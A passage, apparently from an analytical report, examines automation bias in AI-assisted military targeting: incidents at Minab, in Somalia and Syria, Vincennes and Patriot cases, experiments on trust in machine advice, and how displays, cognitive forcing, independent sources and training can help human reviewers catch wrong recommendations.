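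If that account is right, the software gave a correct warning and people overrode it, which is the opposite of trusting a machine too much. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that the military also missed a note identifying the site as a school. The article's headline mentions both AI target selection and the missed note, but the specific faults it describes are in the target databases. Some targeting experts hope that automatic checks against public maps would catch such errors. An extra alert would help only if someone had to respond to it before the strike could go ahead.

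The law required the attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target. Whether they did depends on when someone last checked the record, who saw the warnings, and what the approver knew, none of which is public. A no-strike list wouldn't have helped if the same outdated data had left the school off it.

There is even less evidence about the role of AI. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that critics blamed overreliance on AI for civilian deaths in the war. Central Command declined to say in March whether AI had played any part at Minab. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Palantir has an interest in saying so, but no published record contradicts it. An old database entry could have led to the same strike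 with or without Maven.

There may still be an indirect link. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials say that the systems largely worked as programmed, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. A faster campaign leaves less time to re-check old targets, and "expediency" would fit that explanation. To test it, investigators would need to know how long staff spent on this target and what else they were handling.

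Investigators of the Iran school strike submitted their findings to Central Command in April, an official told CNN in a report carried by KEYT. The official said further review had caused the delay in releasing them, because the failures went back years. In May the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). The Pentagon still hadn't released them by 26 November, when O'Connor's article appeared.

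### Did Maven increase civilian deaths in Somalia?

A single strike can't show whether targeting software makes mistakes more or less common. In November 2026 the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept tried to answer that question for Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven's image-recognition software in December 2017. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, compared Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in the two years before and the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures:

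| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. Deaths per strike also rose, from 0.39 before Maven to 0.52 after. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so the additional strikes account for roughly 35 of the 54 extra deaths.

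The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from roughly nine in 64 to 31 in 153, but these numbers are small. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in four.

Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a strict standard for strikes there. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of that decision from those of the software. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed, and that it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

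Adjusting for the number of strikes wouldn't fully solve the problem either, because Maven may have led to more strikes by finding more targets. If so, some of those 35 deaths would be an effect of the software. A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with similar ones that didn't, under the same rules.

Shabibi's more cautious conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, is sound. It challenges advocates' claim that AI makes targeting more precise. But the same data can't rule out that civilian deaths would have risen even further without Maven.

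One drone strike, in 2018, led to a detailed inquiry. The Pentagon acknowledged that the strike had killed a woman and a child but found that the team had followed standard procedures, according to the Pulitzer Center (2023). It is not known whether Maven was involved.

### A correct detection in Syria

A 2019 attack in Syria provides more direct evidence of Maven's role. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) draws on Manson's book to describe the US raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor, Barakat, told NPR that he and two friends were farm labourers on their way home. Both friends died, and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

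If Barakat is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle near the raid. The mistake was deciding that the people in it were a threat, which detecting a vehicle can't establish.

No official findings on another mistaken strike from the 2026 war appear to be public. Even internal records may be of limited use. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a spokesperson said in March that the US military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific airstrikes. In 1988 the Navy could reconstruct which buttons most of the Vincennes's console operators had pressed, but not those pressed by Rogers and his two chief advisers.

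### Five kinds of failure

The three best-known cases went wrong in different places. The Minab column relies on press accounts.

| Failure | Vincennes | Patriot | Minab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | A transponder reply attached to the wrong aircraft | Failed transponder identification | Outdated target data |
| Wrong classification | The crew took an airliner for an F-14 | The software took two aircraft for missiles | Staff took a school for part of a naval base |
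| Misread display | Crew members reported a descent during a climb | None in the public summary | A note about the school went unnoticed |
| Weak rules | Silence counted against an aircraft that may not have heard the warnings | Largely automatic procedures in crowded skies | Staff could bypass warnings to re-verify |
| Unexamined approval | An adviser passed on reports without checking his own display | Operators had learned to trust the software | Not public |

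The Vincennes column is the most certain because the Navy kept the tapes and published much of what they contained. A vague entry for Minab may only mean that the Pentagon hasn't released the evidence. The Somalia figures don't fit in the table because they describe a trend, not the cause of any one strike.

Approving an attack without checking the information behind it rarely causes the original error, but it leaves the other failures undetected. The check needed to catch an error differs from case to case. On the Vincennes, a glance at the right display would have shown that the report of a descent was false. A Patriot operator who looked again would have seen the same wrong icon, and an officer who checked the Minab coordinates against the target database could have found that they matched exactly.

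## Do people trust machine advice too much or too little?

A Patriot crew that believes a wrong icon trusts the machine too much, while an officer who clicks past a correct warning trusts it too little. Training people out of one mistake could push them towards the other. Experiments have produced both. In one, people gave up correct answers because a robot disagreed with them at random. In another, trainee officers who saw software labels on a video decided much as they would have without them. Much of the difference probably comes from what the researchers let participants see and told them about the machine.

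### How automation bias arises

Accepting a recommendation takes almost no effort compared with checking it. The officer at the base could study the track's history, look for a flight plan and ring civilian controllers, or simply believe the software, which is especially tempting when thirty other tracks need attention. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues link automation bias to the idea that the brain is a "cognitive miser", which saves energy by simplifying hard decisions.

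Fear of blame can also lead officers to accept a machine's advice. Someone who acts on the advice can share responsibility for a disaster with the machine, or with the commanders who authorised its use, which psychologists call "moral buffering". An officer who refuses has no such protection, because if a missile then hits the base, there will be a record that the software was right. But fear of blame can also encourage refusal. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research in which people judged harmful inaction less severely than harmful action, even when the outcomes were equally bad, which would make refusing a strike feel safer than approving one.

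Long runs of correct advice also make people check less. The chance of seeing 50 correct recommendations in a row is about 0.5 per cent if one in ten is wrong, but about 60 per cent if one in 100 is wrong, so with the more accurate system a reviewer could easily work a whole shift without finding an error. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

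Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong machine advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. Every reader began with the same ten correct suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much of the fall was due to them.

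Checking less can be reasonable. Suppose ten of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and an officer's own check gives the wrong answer one time in ten. An officer who always follows the check will stop nine of the ten bad recommendations but refuse 99 of the 990 good ones. That makes 100 mistakes, including the bad recommendation that gets through, compared with ten if the officer had accepted everything. If all mistakes were equally serious, the officer should defer to the software. But refusing a launch may only delay a second look, while approving a shot at an airliner could kill everyone on board. The right amount of trust therefore depends on what the officer is approving.

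### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, and an error of omission is failing to act because the software gave no prompt.

*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) describes naval operators who search sonar images of the seabed for threats, using an aid that highlights places where a threat may lie. They can make an error of commission by reporting a highlighted rock as a threat, or an error of omission by passing over a real threat because the aid did not highlight it.

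Omissions are harder to count because a log of approvals includes every bad recommendation that an officer accepted, but not the aircraft that the software never flagged. Omissions may also be common in quiet periods. Smith and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to stop searching once they have found one target and give up sooner when targets are rare.

The same literature helps to explain algorithm aversion. An aid that raises many false alarms creates extra work and leads people to ignore it, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. The kind of mistake also matters. When an aid failed on targets that were easy to see, people relied on it less, even though it was perfect on the difficult ones. People can recognise a machine's mistakes most easily in the cases where they need its help least, so an officer who has watched the software mislabel an obvious airliner may later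 ignore it when it correctly identifies a bomber.

### The same task for cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues looked for both too much and too little trust in a single task. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy by the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds and with some of the aircraft's features partly or fully hidden.

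In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received a recommendation from a "team member", and could then keep their first answer or change it. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. The researchers described the team member as either an AI or a human analyst, and said that it had either undergone extensive testing and training or was still undergoing them.

The 236 military participants were cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who took the survey in May 2025. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 civilians from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. To make the groups similar, they chose civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university. The main results cover only AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check it.

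| | West Point cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected correct advice, as the researchers define it | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Modelled chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The percentages in the second and fourth rows differ mainly because they have different denominators. The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are shares of all counted trials, including those where there was no wrong advice to follow. For an officer who has just received a wrong recommendation, the relevant figure is the share of wrong-advice trials in which people followed the advice. Since the advice was wrong about half the time, that share is 20 of roughly 258 for cadets, or 7.8 per cent, and 143 of roughly 796 for civilians, or 18 per cent. The model's estimates of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent are close to these because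 it also uses only trials with wrong advice (870 of them), though it adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and attitudes to it.

The difference between the groups is large, but its cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may have helped the cadets, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Cadets were also better at the task, answering 77 per cent correctly in practice. Civilians got 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing between two answers, so they had good reason to take advice. A difference remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but the model can't adjust for everything that distinguishes someone who chooses West Point, or for three years in which AI became much more familiar.

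The figures for rejecting correct advice probably overstate how much the cadets distrusted the machine. If about half the advice was correct, they "rejected" correct advice in 229 of roughly 258 cases, or nearly 90%. Such strong distrust is implausible in people who said they were excited about AI, and the high rate more likely comes from how rejection was defined. Kahn and colleagues count people as following advice only if they switch their answer to match it, so a cadet who started with the right answer and kept it seems to count as having rejected correct advice. The researchers say their measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

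Across all the conditions, the cadets switched answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was not. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference to them. Civilians switched about equally often whatever the researchers had said about testing. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser would be sensible in a real headquarters if the claims about testing were true, but it did not help the cadets in the experiment because the "well tested" adviser was wrong just as often.

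### Machine advice and human advice

The finding of no automation bias in strike approvals, cited earlier, comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026) by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, which reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers built a close replica of a decision-support system in use for military targeting.

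Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. The gap was widest when the strike was likely to cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The number of participants and their military background make this the strongest evidence that soldiers don't automatically defer to targeting software.

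If officers approve fewer strikes when software proposes them than when a person does, that is stronger evidence that they prefer human advice than that they catch the software's mistakes. Suppose, as an invented example, that only 50 of 100 proposed strikes should go ahead, and that officers approve 70 when a person proposes them and 60 when software does. The officers trust the software less than they trust a colleague, but they still approve at least ten of its strikes that they should have refused. To find out whether officers trust either source too much, researchers have to know which proposals were wrong and how many of those the officers approved.

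The experiment also doesn't contradict the Israeli officers who described approving names from Lavender in about 20 seconds each, because a junior officer may distrust the software but be under orders to approve its output. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an army's procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the senior people who made that decision are at fault.

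Surveys of trust have the same limitation. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, asked senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to rate their trust in imaginary AI systems. The survey took place in October 2023. Each officer read nine descriptions of a system in a large war, which varied its purpose, precision, degree of autonomy, regulation and expected casualties, among other features. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was:

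- 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise
- 0.68 when people and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous
- 0.47 when the system caused the largest number of civilian deaths

The officers also trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and more with international regulation than without it. One officer wanted accuracy above 95 per cent from any strike system that had no human to hold accountable.

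These preferences are reasonable and don't suggest blind faith in machines. But Lushenko told the officers how precise each system was, whereas an approver at a screen usually has to guess and may get no reliable feedback for weeks. Officers can also approve technologies they don't trust, which Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, calls "a serious problem".

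In some settings it hardly matters whether advice comes from a person or a machine. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with an assistant that gathered intelligence and helped to validate targets. The assistant was a humanlike robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. The cadets then had to choose how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. After their first choice, the assistant advised them in writing to minimise total deaths, even though this meant sacrificing civilians.

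Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot assistant changed their choice, as did ten of the 21 with a human assistant, almost the same proportion. When the assistant then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. The dilemma had no correct answer, so these changes were not errors. The results suggest that the last argument someone hears before deciding can matter more than whether a person or a machine made it. The groups are too small to rule out a modest difference between robot and human advisers.

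### Visible evidence and remembered evidence

Dobos and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, who could see the target for themselves. Each played a gunner protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission and watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared. In each clip, they either clicked the mouse to shoot or let the video run to the end. Their orders required positive identification of hostile intent before shooting.

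The strangers carried a rifle, a gun, a camera or a phone, and their clothing or sex varied. Some clips had labels like those that image-recognition software produces, and some of these labels were wrong. Whether a clip had correct labels, incorrect labels or none made no statistically significant difference to whether participants made the right decision.

The task was hard enough for help to matter. In one series of clips, participants were much more likely to decide correctly when the stranger had a rifle than a camera. If the researchers used a standard logit model, which converts such effects into probabilities, their estimates imply about 93 per cent correct decisions for the rifle and 29 per cent for the camera in the sharper footage. Correct labels could have prevented many wrongful shots at people with cameras, but there is no sign that they did. With only 81 participants, though,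 the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found instead that people trusted machine advice too much when they had to rely on memory. Participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave advice, and participants could change their answer. They then decided whether to fire a missile, having been reminded that mistakes could kill children.

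The robot disagreed with participants at random in half of the 12 rounds. The first experiment, with 135 people, used a life-sized humanoid robot or a projection of it. The second, with 423 people online, compared animated robots that were more and less humanlike.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision about killing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
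| Correct before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance had little effect. People changed their answers 65 per cent of the time even for a plain machine that gave its opinion in a text box. Those who kept their answer after the robot agreed became about 16 percentage points more confident, even though its opinion contained no information.

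The participants' deference was less foolish than the results suggest. They had no feedback on their answers, so they couldn't easily discover that the robot was choosing at random, and in the second experiment they rated it as better at the task than themselves. Suppose someone who is right 72 per cent of the time believes that the robot is right 80 per cent of the time, and that the two make mistakes independently. The chance that the robot is right and the person wrong is then 0.80 × 0.28 = 0.224, and the chance of the reverse is 0.20 × 0.72 = 0.144. Given those beliefs, the person would expect the robot to be right in 61 per cent of disagreements (0.224 / 0.368), so changing their answer is the better choice.

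The calculation was sound, but the 80 per cent figure it used was wrong. An officer who has no record of how often the software fails can reason carefully and still approve a wrong target. Participants still made some good use of their own knowledge. They were less likely to change their first answer when it was correct, and those who kept their answer had been more confident than those who switched.

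Holbrook and colleagues warn that their task does not resemble real military identification and that they did not test military personnel. But its main feature, having to judge an object without being able to look again, does occur in practice. An approver who sees a symbol after the sensor has lost the object is in much the same position as someone trying to remember an image.

### Why the results differ

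Access to the evidence seems to matter most. People who could look at a rifle or a wing tip mostly relied on their eyes, while people who could no longer see the evidence relied on the robot. This is an inference from comparing experiments that also differed in their participants and tasks, since no single experiment varied only access to the evidence.

Warnings may explain part of the difference. Dobos and colleagues told participants that the labels could be wrong, and suspect that some people therefore ignored the labels. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested the wording of such warnings on 175 students in an invented medical task. Students told that the AI was wrong 20 per cent of the time followed its bad advice less often than those told that it was right 80 per cent of the time, though the two statements mean the same. In a later experiment,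 participants who received a warning still made more errors than those who worked without the AI. Holbrook's robot also said that it could make mistakes, and most people still deferred to it. A warning to check the advice can't help much if people have nothing to check it against.

The effect of time pressure is less clear. Kahn's cadets had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft and mostly kept their answers. Holbrook's participants mostly changed theirs, even though they had unlimited time once the image reappeared. A deadline can prevent people from checking a machine's advice, as it could for the officer with 84 seconds, but people also defer to the machine when they have no deadline.

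High stakes seem to make people more careful about killing, which is easy to confuse with distrust of machines. Holbrook's participants were less willing to change an answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian". The Israeli experiments separated the two effects by comparing the same kind of strike with human and machine sources, and the extra reluctance towards the machine was greatest when many civilians were at risk. But nobody dies if a decision in a simulation is wrong. An officer defending a base has to fear both a missile attack and an inquiry, and fear of the attack is a reason to approve the shot.

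The participants also ranged from students and members of the public to trainee officers and serving personnel. Cadets have some relevant training but have not spent years using a particular system. They may be more alert than a tired operator, or less able to spot a plausible mistake. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating their experiment with sergeants, experienced officers and other branches of the armed forces.

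### Weeks of routine approvals

None of these experiments reproduces the job that worries critics most, which is approving similar recommendations day after day when nearly all are right. Kahn's participants made 10 identifications, and Dobos and Holbrook's made 12. Tossell's cadets spent three months with their assistants, but the researchers measured the effect of advice in only one dilemma.

The experiments also contain far more errors than a useful system would make. Kahn's advisers were wrong about half the time, which gives researchers plenty of mistakes to study but prevents the long runs of correct advice that encourage people to stop checking. If a system were wrong 2 per cent of the time, researchers would need 5,000 approvals to observe 100 wrong recommendations, which would take almost 28 hours at 20 seconds each. They could divide the work among many participants, but then no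 participant would experience the monotony of approving mostly correct advice for hours.

Smith and colleagues come closest to studying a long shift. They tested 36 active-duty personnel trained in undersea search over more than 24 hours without sleep. Each participant did one session without a highlighting aid while alert, then three with it as they grew more tired. The aid missed some threats and highlighted some harmless objects, and it behaved the same way throughout.

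People's accuracy with the aid remained steady as they tired, but their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right, and they trusted the aid less even though it had not changed. In real missions, the navy uses operators' confidence ratings to help decide what to send to confirm or destroy an object, so a badly judged rating can mislead the next person in the chain. The experiment doesn't show that the aid protected people from fatigue, because nobody worked without it while tired. It also tested people over one sleepless day, which is a different strain from a month of uneventful days.

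### When better software makes for worse review

A long run of correct recommendations can make reviewers check less, which can cancel out an improvement in the software. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and a reviewer catches 60 per cent of the wrong ones, so 40 go through. The developers then halve the error rate, so only 50 recommendations are wrong. The reviewer now sees fewer mistakes, checks less and catches only 20 per cent of the wrong ones, so 40 still go through.

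Before the improvement, 10 per cent of the software's recommendations were wrong and the reviewer accepted 40 per cent of those, so 4 per cent of all recommendations ended in a wrong action (0.10 × 0.40). After it, 5 per cent were wrong but the reviewer accepted 80 per cent of those, so the result was still 4 per cent (0.05 × 0.80). If the reviewer had still caught 60 per cent of the errors, the result would have fallen to 2 per cent. If the reviewer had caught 10 per cent, it would have risen to 4.5 per cent, and the better software would have made the outcome worse.

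The improvement may still have some value. Suppose the reviewer at first also refuses 10 per cent of the correct recommendations, but later trusts the software more and refuses only 2 per cent.

| | Original software | Improved software |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 50 |
| Share of them that the reviewer catches | 60% | 20% |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 40 | 40 |
| Correct recommendations refused | 90 of 900 | 19 of 950 |
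| Share of all approvals that are wrong | 4.7% | 4.1% |

A commander who mainly fears missing real threats would prefer the improved software, because the reviewer refuses 71 fewer correct recommendations. Civilians would be no safer from the 40 wrong recommendations. A supplier could truthfully advertise half as many software errors, and the records could show fewer refusals, even if the number of mistaken attacks had not fallen.

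All the figures in this example are invented. Lyell and Coiera's review makes it plausible that reviewers would check less, but it doesn't show that their catch rate would fall from 60 to 20 per cent.

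## What helps a reviewer catch a wrong recommendation?

The reviewer in the last example caught fewer errors as the software improved, so the number of wrong recommendations that went through stayed at 40. To reduce that number, a commander has to keep the reviewer checking, by changing either the screen or the way the unit works. Many of the remedies take time, and the officer at the base has only 84 seconds.

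### Showing how often the software is right

One rifle-mounted device sends a laser query to whoever is in the sights, and a working transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If no reply comes, the person may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) studied how people use such a device in simulated combat, and Bryant (2009) summarises the results in *Combat Identification (15au)*.

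How a soldier should treat silence depends on how often friends fail to reply. Leaving civilians aside, the soldier should shoot only if what they see is more likely to come from an enemy than from a friend by at least this factor:

(friends ÷ enemies among silent targets) × (harm of shooting a friend ÷ harm of sparing an enemy)

Suppose shooting a friend is four times as bad as sparing an enemy. If 20 of 100 silent targets are friends, the odds that a silent target is a friend are 20 to 80, or 0.25, and multiplying by four gives a factor of 1. If a third are friends, the odds are 0.5 and the factor is 2, so the soldier needs twice as much evidence before shooting. Wang and colleagues compared the threshold people used with the best one, which shows whether they relied on the device too much or too little.

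Participants struggled to judge the device's reliability from experience. They relied on it about as much as they trusted it, but their trust didn't match its true reliability. When the researchers told them the true figure, both trust and reliance became appropriate. This is the best evidence for putting a reliability figure on the screen, and the figure takes a second or two to read.

Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) tested ways to display the reliability of an identification device. According to Bryant, people told friend from enemy better with a graphic that faded as reliability fell, and they relied on the device more appropriately when one graphic showed both the identity and its reliability than when the two were shown separately.

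In *Utilizing graphical formats to convey uncertainty in a decisionmaking task* (2002), Finger and Bisantz degraded or blended the radar icons for hostile and friendly contacts to show doubt about a contact's identity. Participants could rank the altered icons by how uncertain they looked. In a simulated radar task, people who saw only degraded icons did as well as or better than those who also saw the probability as a number. A later series of experiments, *Displaying uncertainty*, found few differences between formats, but performance improved when the information was more specific.

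A faded red symbol would let the officer distinguish a 70 per cent score from a 99 per cent one at a glance. But the map standard has no such symbol, and an operator might mistake a faded one for an old track. The score also has to be accurate, and *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites research showing that modern neural networks are often wrong when their stated confidence is high.

A newer experiment, using a task similar to dispatch approval, had less encouraging results. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) asked 131 students to choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 200 missions. Software recommended one and was right 75 per cent of the time. The students had up to 25 seconds to accept or refuse its advice, and learned after each mission whether they had been right. About half also saw whether the software was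 "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and knew that these labels meant 90 and 60 per cent.

The labels were accurate, and students used them. They caught 74 per cent of the wrong advice marked "somewhat confident" but only 64 per cent of the wrong advice marked "highly confident". In every 100 missions, they accepted about five of the 20 errors with the lower label and two of the five with the higher one. Students with labels were more careful with "somewhat confident" advice and less careful with "highly confident" advice, so they accepted about seven errors in total, the same as students without labels.

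*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes another experiment in which confidence scores changed what people accepted without improving their decisions, because people struggled with the same cases as the machine. The officer may have this problem too, since a silent aircraft on an odd route is hard for both a classifier and a person to identify. A low score should therefore prompt a search for new evidence, because looking longer at the same track won't help much.

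### Judging before seeing the advice

Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing" for steps that make people think before they accept an answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists for this purpose. Decision-support software can hide its recommendation until the reviewer has entered a judgement, or prompt the reviewer to explain why the recommendation might be wrong.

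*AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that such steps have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations in one-off decisions. But in a study of 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients might become violent, three forcing steps failed to reduce bias, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people often found the most effective steps frustrating or cumbersome. A tired crew might learn to click through them.

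Making a judgment before seeing the recommendation gives little protection to a reviewer who has no evidence to check it against. Holbrook's participants also identified the target before hearing from the robot, and most still changed their answers when it disagreed.

A first judgement can also be wrong and hard to give up. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people visual puzzles to solve before showing them an AI's answer. Participants got 37 per cent right alone and 50 per cent after seeing the answer, although the researchers had told them the AI was right about 76 per cent of the time. The more confident they were at first, the less often they switched. No comparison group saw the AI's answer immediately, so the experiment can't show how much of this reluctance to switch came from answering first.

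An intelligence warning at the base could also bias an officer's first judgement before any software is involved. Bryant describes an experiment in which 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village. Those warned of a general threat were slightly more likely to mistake a friend or a neutral person for an enemy.

Entering a provisional identity before seeing the recommendation adds little time, because the officer has to read the track anyway. If reading takes ten seconds and entering the identity takes four, the officer has 70 seconds left when the recommendation appears.

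### A second source with separate errors

Another source of information helps a reviewer most when its errors are independent of the software's. Different screens may draw on the same database, so they are not always independent sources. The officer's map, the identification officer's list and the display at the neighbouring base may all show "hostile" because they share a track record that one classifier labelled.

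Suppose a classifier and a second source each mislabel one aircraft in ten. If their errors are unrelated, both mislabel the same aircraft only one time in 100, and the second source exposes nine-tenths of the classifier's errors. If errors in a shared database mislead both about 5 per cent of aircraft, and the rest of their errors are unrelated, both mislabel about 5.3 per cent, and the second source exposes fewer than half of the classifier's errors. The officer sees two sources agreeing in both cases.

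To find the overlap between two sources, someone has to trace each one back to where its data came from. A useful test is whether a single typing error could make both sources wrong. At Minab, rechecking the reportedly outdated target database would not have provided a second source, but fresh imagery might have exposed the mistake. A language model's summary of the reports that the classifier used isn't a second source either, even if the wording is different.

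Civilian air traffic controllers have their own radar and speak to pilots, so they are a good second source on aircraft near the base. Calling them takes 40 seconds and reading the flight plans takes another 25, which leaves five of the 70 seconds. If the identification officer makes the call while the approving officer reads the plans, 30 seconds are left.

### When explanations help

Some explanations lead people to accept good advice more often but don't help them spot bad advice. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in the same drone experiment. For half the missions, the display showed how the software had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account. A student could catch an error by noticing that the software had left out the rain.

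Among students who saw no confidence labels, the fuller display cut refusals of good advice from about 11 to seven in every 100 missions, which a commander short of drones would welcome. It didn't help the students catch wrong recommendations, which they still accepted in about seven of every 100 missions. Correct decisions took about a second less with the explanation.

In the visual puzzles that Cohen and colleagues used, explanations made people more confident but no more accurate. The team found the opposite with 80 people and verbal logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 60 per cent of these questions. People who saw only its answers scored 48.5 per cent, while those who also saw a language model's reasoning scored 72.5 per cent, better than the AI itself. Even so, they replaced fewer than half of its wrong answers with the right one. (An approver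 has an easier job, since refusing a bad recommendation doesn't require knowing the correct answer.)

A careful reader can sometimes find a flaw in a written argument. A label on a radar track is more like a visual puzzle, and a fluent explanation of it may only make the officer more confident. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), however, the type of explanation affected neither people's confidence nor their reported reliance on the system.

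The effort of checking probably explains much of this variation. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the advice was easier than doing the task alone. "Closing fast, silent, no flight plan" is a poor explanation by this measure, because it fits a business jet with a dead radio as well as a bomber. "No match in a flight-plan list last updated six minutes ago" is better, because it gives the officer something to check and a reason the software might be wrong.

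### Army and Navy crews with similar machines

The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis offer their crews much the same manual and automatic modes. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compare how the two services prepared people to use them.

| | Army, Patriot | Navy, Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Normal practice | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Several qualified sailors work on identifying a track, even in automatic modes |
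| Training | Critics said it stressed "rote drills" over judgement | A 1991 manual warns that transponder equipment may be faulty |
| Attitude to the machine | Trust it and react quickly | Question it and take responsibility |

The Army's habits carried over into modes in which a person made the decision. In some of the 2003 friendly-fire incidents, Patriot only recommended engagements, and an operator confirmed a shot at a misidentified track.

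Adding a human step didn't solve the problem. After the Tornado was shot down, the Army put launchers on standby so that nobody could fire without a deliberate action. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a tactical director then ordered launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, and the system automatically engaged the Navy F/A-18. The director either didn't know the order would have this effect or forgot it under pressure.

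A weakness of the Navy's approach is that sailors who are properly sceptical of the equipment can still kill civilians if the rule for doubtful cases is to shoot. Under the Navy's manual, crews who get no transponder reply should send as many aircraft as possible to look, which is good advice, but if time is short they "must assume that the contact is an enemy". The manual appeared three years after the crew of the Vincennes had treated an airliner's silence as a sign of hostility.

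The comparison can't prove that either approach is safer, because there were so few accidents and the crews faced different threats. But it does give good reason to train people on the machine's failures. That training happens beforehand, so it takes up none of the officer's 84 seconds. CSET recommends formal examinations for operators involved in lethal operations and regular recertification of their units. An exam could include a dead radio, an out-of-date flight plan and a button that does more than its label suggests.

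### Planted errors, workload limits and records

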